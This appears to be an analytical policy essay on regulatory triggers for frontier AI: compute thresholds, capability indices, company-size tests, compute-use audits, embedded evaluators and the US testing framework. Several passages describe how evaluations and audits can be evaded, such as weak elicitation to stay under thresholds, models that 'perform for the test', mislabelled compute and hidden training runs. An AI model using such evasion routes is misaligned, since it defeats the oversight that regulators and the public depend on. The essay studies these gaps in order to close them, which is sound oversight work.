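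The result also depends on elicitation, meaning how hard the testers try to get the model's best performance. On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score at low effort by about 80 percentage points. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could choose the weaker setup without changing the model. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, object more generally that oversight built on benchmarks fails to capture how models "perform for the test", and propose governing through inquiry instead. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that the abilities that matter most to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

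Kaplan argues that understating a capability index would hurt a developer more than distorting its loss. This is convincing for a general index and a model on public sale, because customers and independent testers would notice if the model was better than its official score. It is much less convincing for dangerous abilities, because few customers would mind if a model seemed to lack them. The argument doesn't apply to unreleased models, which have no customers. For example, outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the AECI scores of its internal models.

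A trigger doesn't need to be as accurate as a safety verdict, though. If crossing a threshold leads only to closer examination, regulators can set the threshold low, require the developer to use its best tools, and accept that some harmless models will be examined.

### Triggers based on the company

Rules can also apply to companies large enough to build dangerous models, regardless of the resources used to train any one model. SB 53's revenue test already does this in part.

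A company trigger suits the way developers now work. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a company can stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, much of what makes it a frontier developer is its experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and a threshold for individual runs can miss most of this work. At 35% utilization, the chips that Epoch AI attributed to Anthropic at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, 130 times California's threshold. A company trigger also covers models that a developer uses only internally.

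Revenue is the easiest company measure to check, because accountants already audit it and listed companies publish it. But a rule based on revenue could miss a well-funded startup, which can train a frontier model before it sells anything. Research spending is more closely tied to developing models, so a rule based on it would cover that startup. However, companies have some freedom over what they call research, and private ones needn't publish the figure.

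Outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute surprisingly well. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the four largest developers are within a factor of about 1.7 of its central estimates, compared with a factor of 31 for its speculative estimates of single models. A rule for companies that use more than 100,000 H100 equivalents would clearly have covered all four at the end of 2025, since the lowest interval starts at 610,000. Regulators could have been confident of that without any disclosure from the developers.

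Company size is a crude guide to danger. A large company may build only harmless models, and a small one may distil a dangerous model from someone else's. A company could also avoid a size trigger by splitting its work among several firms, although counting affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue, makes this harder. A trigger based on company size is therefore best suited to duties that belong to the company, such as securing its computers, protecting employees who report problems and assessing risks from internal use. Duties that concern a particular product, such as testing before release, still need a trigger based on the product.

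### Logging and auditing all compute

Regulators learn much more from a rule based on total compute if they also know what the compute is used for. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three public measurements: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. It published a snapshot of all three from inside the company. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

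Anthropic's snapshot gives rivals and regulators a format to copy, but the company chose the categories and assigned its own work to them. Another developer could classify the same work differently and appear to devote less to capabilities. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) set out a procedure that an outsider could check. They designed it to verify an agreed slowdown in which companies would shift compute away from improving their models, but the records would also be useful for a threshold.

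It starts with a database of all the compute a company uses, measured in chip-hours. Each entry records who ran the job, on which type of chip and when. Entries for research jobs also include the code, the datasets and links to any further jobs or AI agents the job started. For jobs that run a finished model, the company records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It also keeps the transcript, unless an agreement with the customer forbids storing it.

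The company then converts the hours on different chips into one unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, using AI classifiers and human reviewers. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, the production of training data, and training itself. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result:

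| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The company publishes these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods and likely errors. It also describes about 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random and weighted by compute. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosure in the company's SB 53 framework at first, and later in a channel that carries real liability, such as its financial reports. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

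The random sample would be quite good at exposing large-scale mislabelling. If 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities category was capabilities work, spread over many projects, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If only 2% was mislabelled, the chance would be 45% for one report and 95% across five. This assumes that the auditor can recognize a mislabelled project from its description.

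Recognizing capabilities work requires a definition, and the boundary is unclear. For example, research on making models follow instructions can make them both safer and more useful. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider the simplest definition, which counts everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one so that companies can still use compute for safety and for giving the public access to models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work, and they would ignore activities that use very little compute.

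Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. The two loopholes that worry them most are capabilities work on outside computers, which never appears in the log, and capabilities work labeled as something else. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade the rules.

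That accuracy would be enough to verify a large shift. In their example, capabilities work falls from about two-thirds of compute to 20%. If the 6% means six percentage points of all compute, the true share after the cut could be 26%, still a big reduction. But that accuracy isn't enough to rule out a single hidden training run. Six percent of Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 is about 71,000 H100 equivalents, which at 35% utilization could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 46 days.

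The logs could still help apply a compute threshold to models the company acknowledges. An auditor could add up the chip-hours of every job that contributed to a model, multiply by the speed of each chip and its utilization, and estimate the model's compute much more accurately than anyone without the logs can. The auditor could also use the total to check whether the company had included synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The drawback is that someone outside the company would see in detail what it is working on.

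### Disclosure in confidence

Developers keep their compute secret mainly from competitors, so lawmakers could require them to disclose it to a regulator rather than the public. A stronger measure is to embed evaluators inside the company, with access to its records and staff. Anthropic has said it plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators with employee-like access, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing.

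The nearest thing to a trial of this arrangement is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

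METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On AECI, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Access to internal models' scores changed the conclusion about the rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate, but thinks those scores rule this out.

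It also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public sentence wasn't false, but readers would have taken it to mean something well short of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

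Most of the evidence behind these conclusions remains secret because the terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

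Readers can therefore learn what informed outsiders believe and roughly how sure they are, but they can't repeat the analysis or settle a disagreement about it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. When METR included models from all developers in the index calculation, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The public can't tell which explanation is right, and the answer directly affects comparisons between developers.

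METR's access to training compute data didn't give the public a figure to compare with the legal thresholds. Anthropic itself gave the upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the year's Claude models a month later.

Evaluators who depend on a company's permission may be reluctant to criticize it, though METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR (2026) publicly found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on risks from automated research, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and poorly framed questions. But Anthropic volunteered for these reviews, and a company with worse results might not. A law could make them mandatory, and Mowshowitz has endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence from Anthropic.

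To apply a compute threshold, the public needs far less information than METR saw. An evaluator could certify only that a model's training compute was between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which would settle its status under both the EU and California thresholds. Competitors would learn little about the model's size or the amount of training text, because even if they knew one, the other could still vary tenfold.

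Evaluators who work with several companies can also make comparisons that no single developer can. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). If it could test each with the same tools and budget, it could rank models that no public leaderboard includes. Companies would have to trust that nothing leaked from one to another. Kaplan's proposal is a partial step toward this, since Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and other developers, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports.

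### How the US government chooses models to test

The federal government uses a capability trigger and confidential disclosure, and it keeps the details of the trigger confidential too. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which companies give national security agencies up to 30 days of early access to new models. The framework covers the companies' "most cyber-capable" systems (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026) and doesn't let the government approve or block a release.

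Those words are still the best public guide to the selection. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the meaning of "frontier model" among the unanswered questions. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalized the framework, but didn't release the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirms that the tests concern hacking, which fits the wording in June. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models as unknown to outsiders, along with who may read the framework and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

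The criterion appears to be cyber capability, with no known role for training compute. Nobody outside the process can say what the threshold is or who decides that a model has crossed it. On CAISI's version of ExploitBench, for example, a threshold of 50% would select Claude Mythos Preview but not GPT-5.5, while a threshold of 40% would select both. The criterion is also circular, because somebody has to test a model's hacking ability before deciding whether the government should test it. Presumably developers use their own test results to decide which models to offer.

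The government could publish its general rule for selecting models without publishing the tests. For example, it could say that it selects models that score above a certain level on a private test. There are reasonable arguments for keeping the tests themselves secret, since publishing them would help developers train for them and could reveal to attackers which abilities the government considers most dangerous. But while the rule remains secret, a developer can't show that it has complied, and the public can't tell whether a model went untested because it was weak or because nobody asked to test it.

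It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. Conner calls it a de facto licensing system. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If officials can effectively delay a release, companies have a stronger claim to know which models qualify.

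### The figure each design still needs

None of these designs removes secrecy entirely, but some of the missing figures are much easier to estimate or check than others.

| Design | Undisclosed figure it still needs | How outsiders or regulators could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers | Each model's training compute | Rough estimates are enough for most leading models; borderline ones need the developer's records |
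| Threshold relative to the largest run | The compute of the largest run anywhere | Confidential reports from every leading developer |
| Score on a capability index | None for released models; scores of internal models | Public tests for released models; evaluators with access for the rest |
| Dangerous-capability test | The result with safeguards off and the best available tools | Tests by the developer or by evaluators with full access |
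| Company revenue | Revenue of private companies | Audited accounts |
| Research spending | The total, and what the company counts as research | Audited accounts with a common definition |
| Total compute | The number and type of chips in use | Outside estimates, or records from cloud companies |
| Audit of all compute | What every job was for, including jobs on outside computers | Company logs and an independent auditor |
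| Disclosure in confidence | Whatever figure the rule uses, which the public may never see | A legal right of access for regulators or evaluators |
| US testing framework | The level of cyber capability that leads to selection | Publication by the government |
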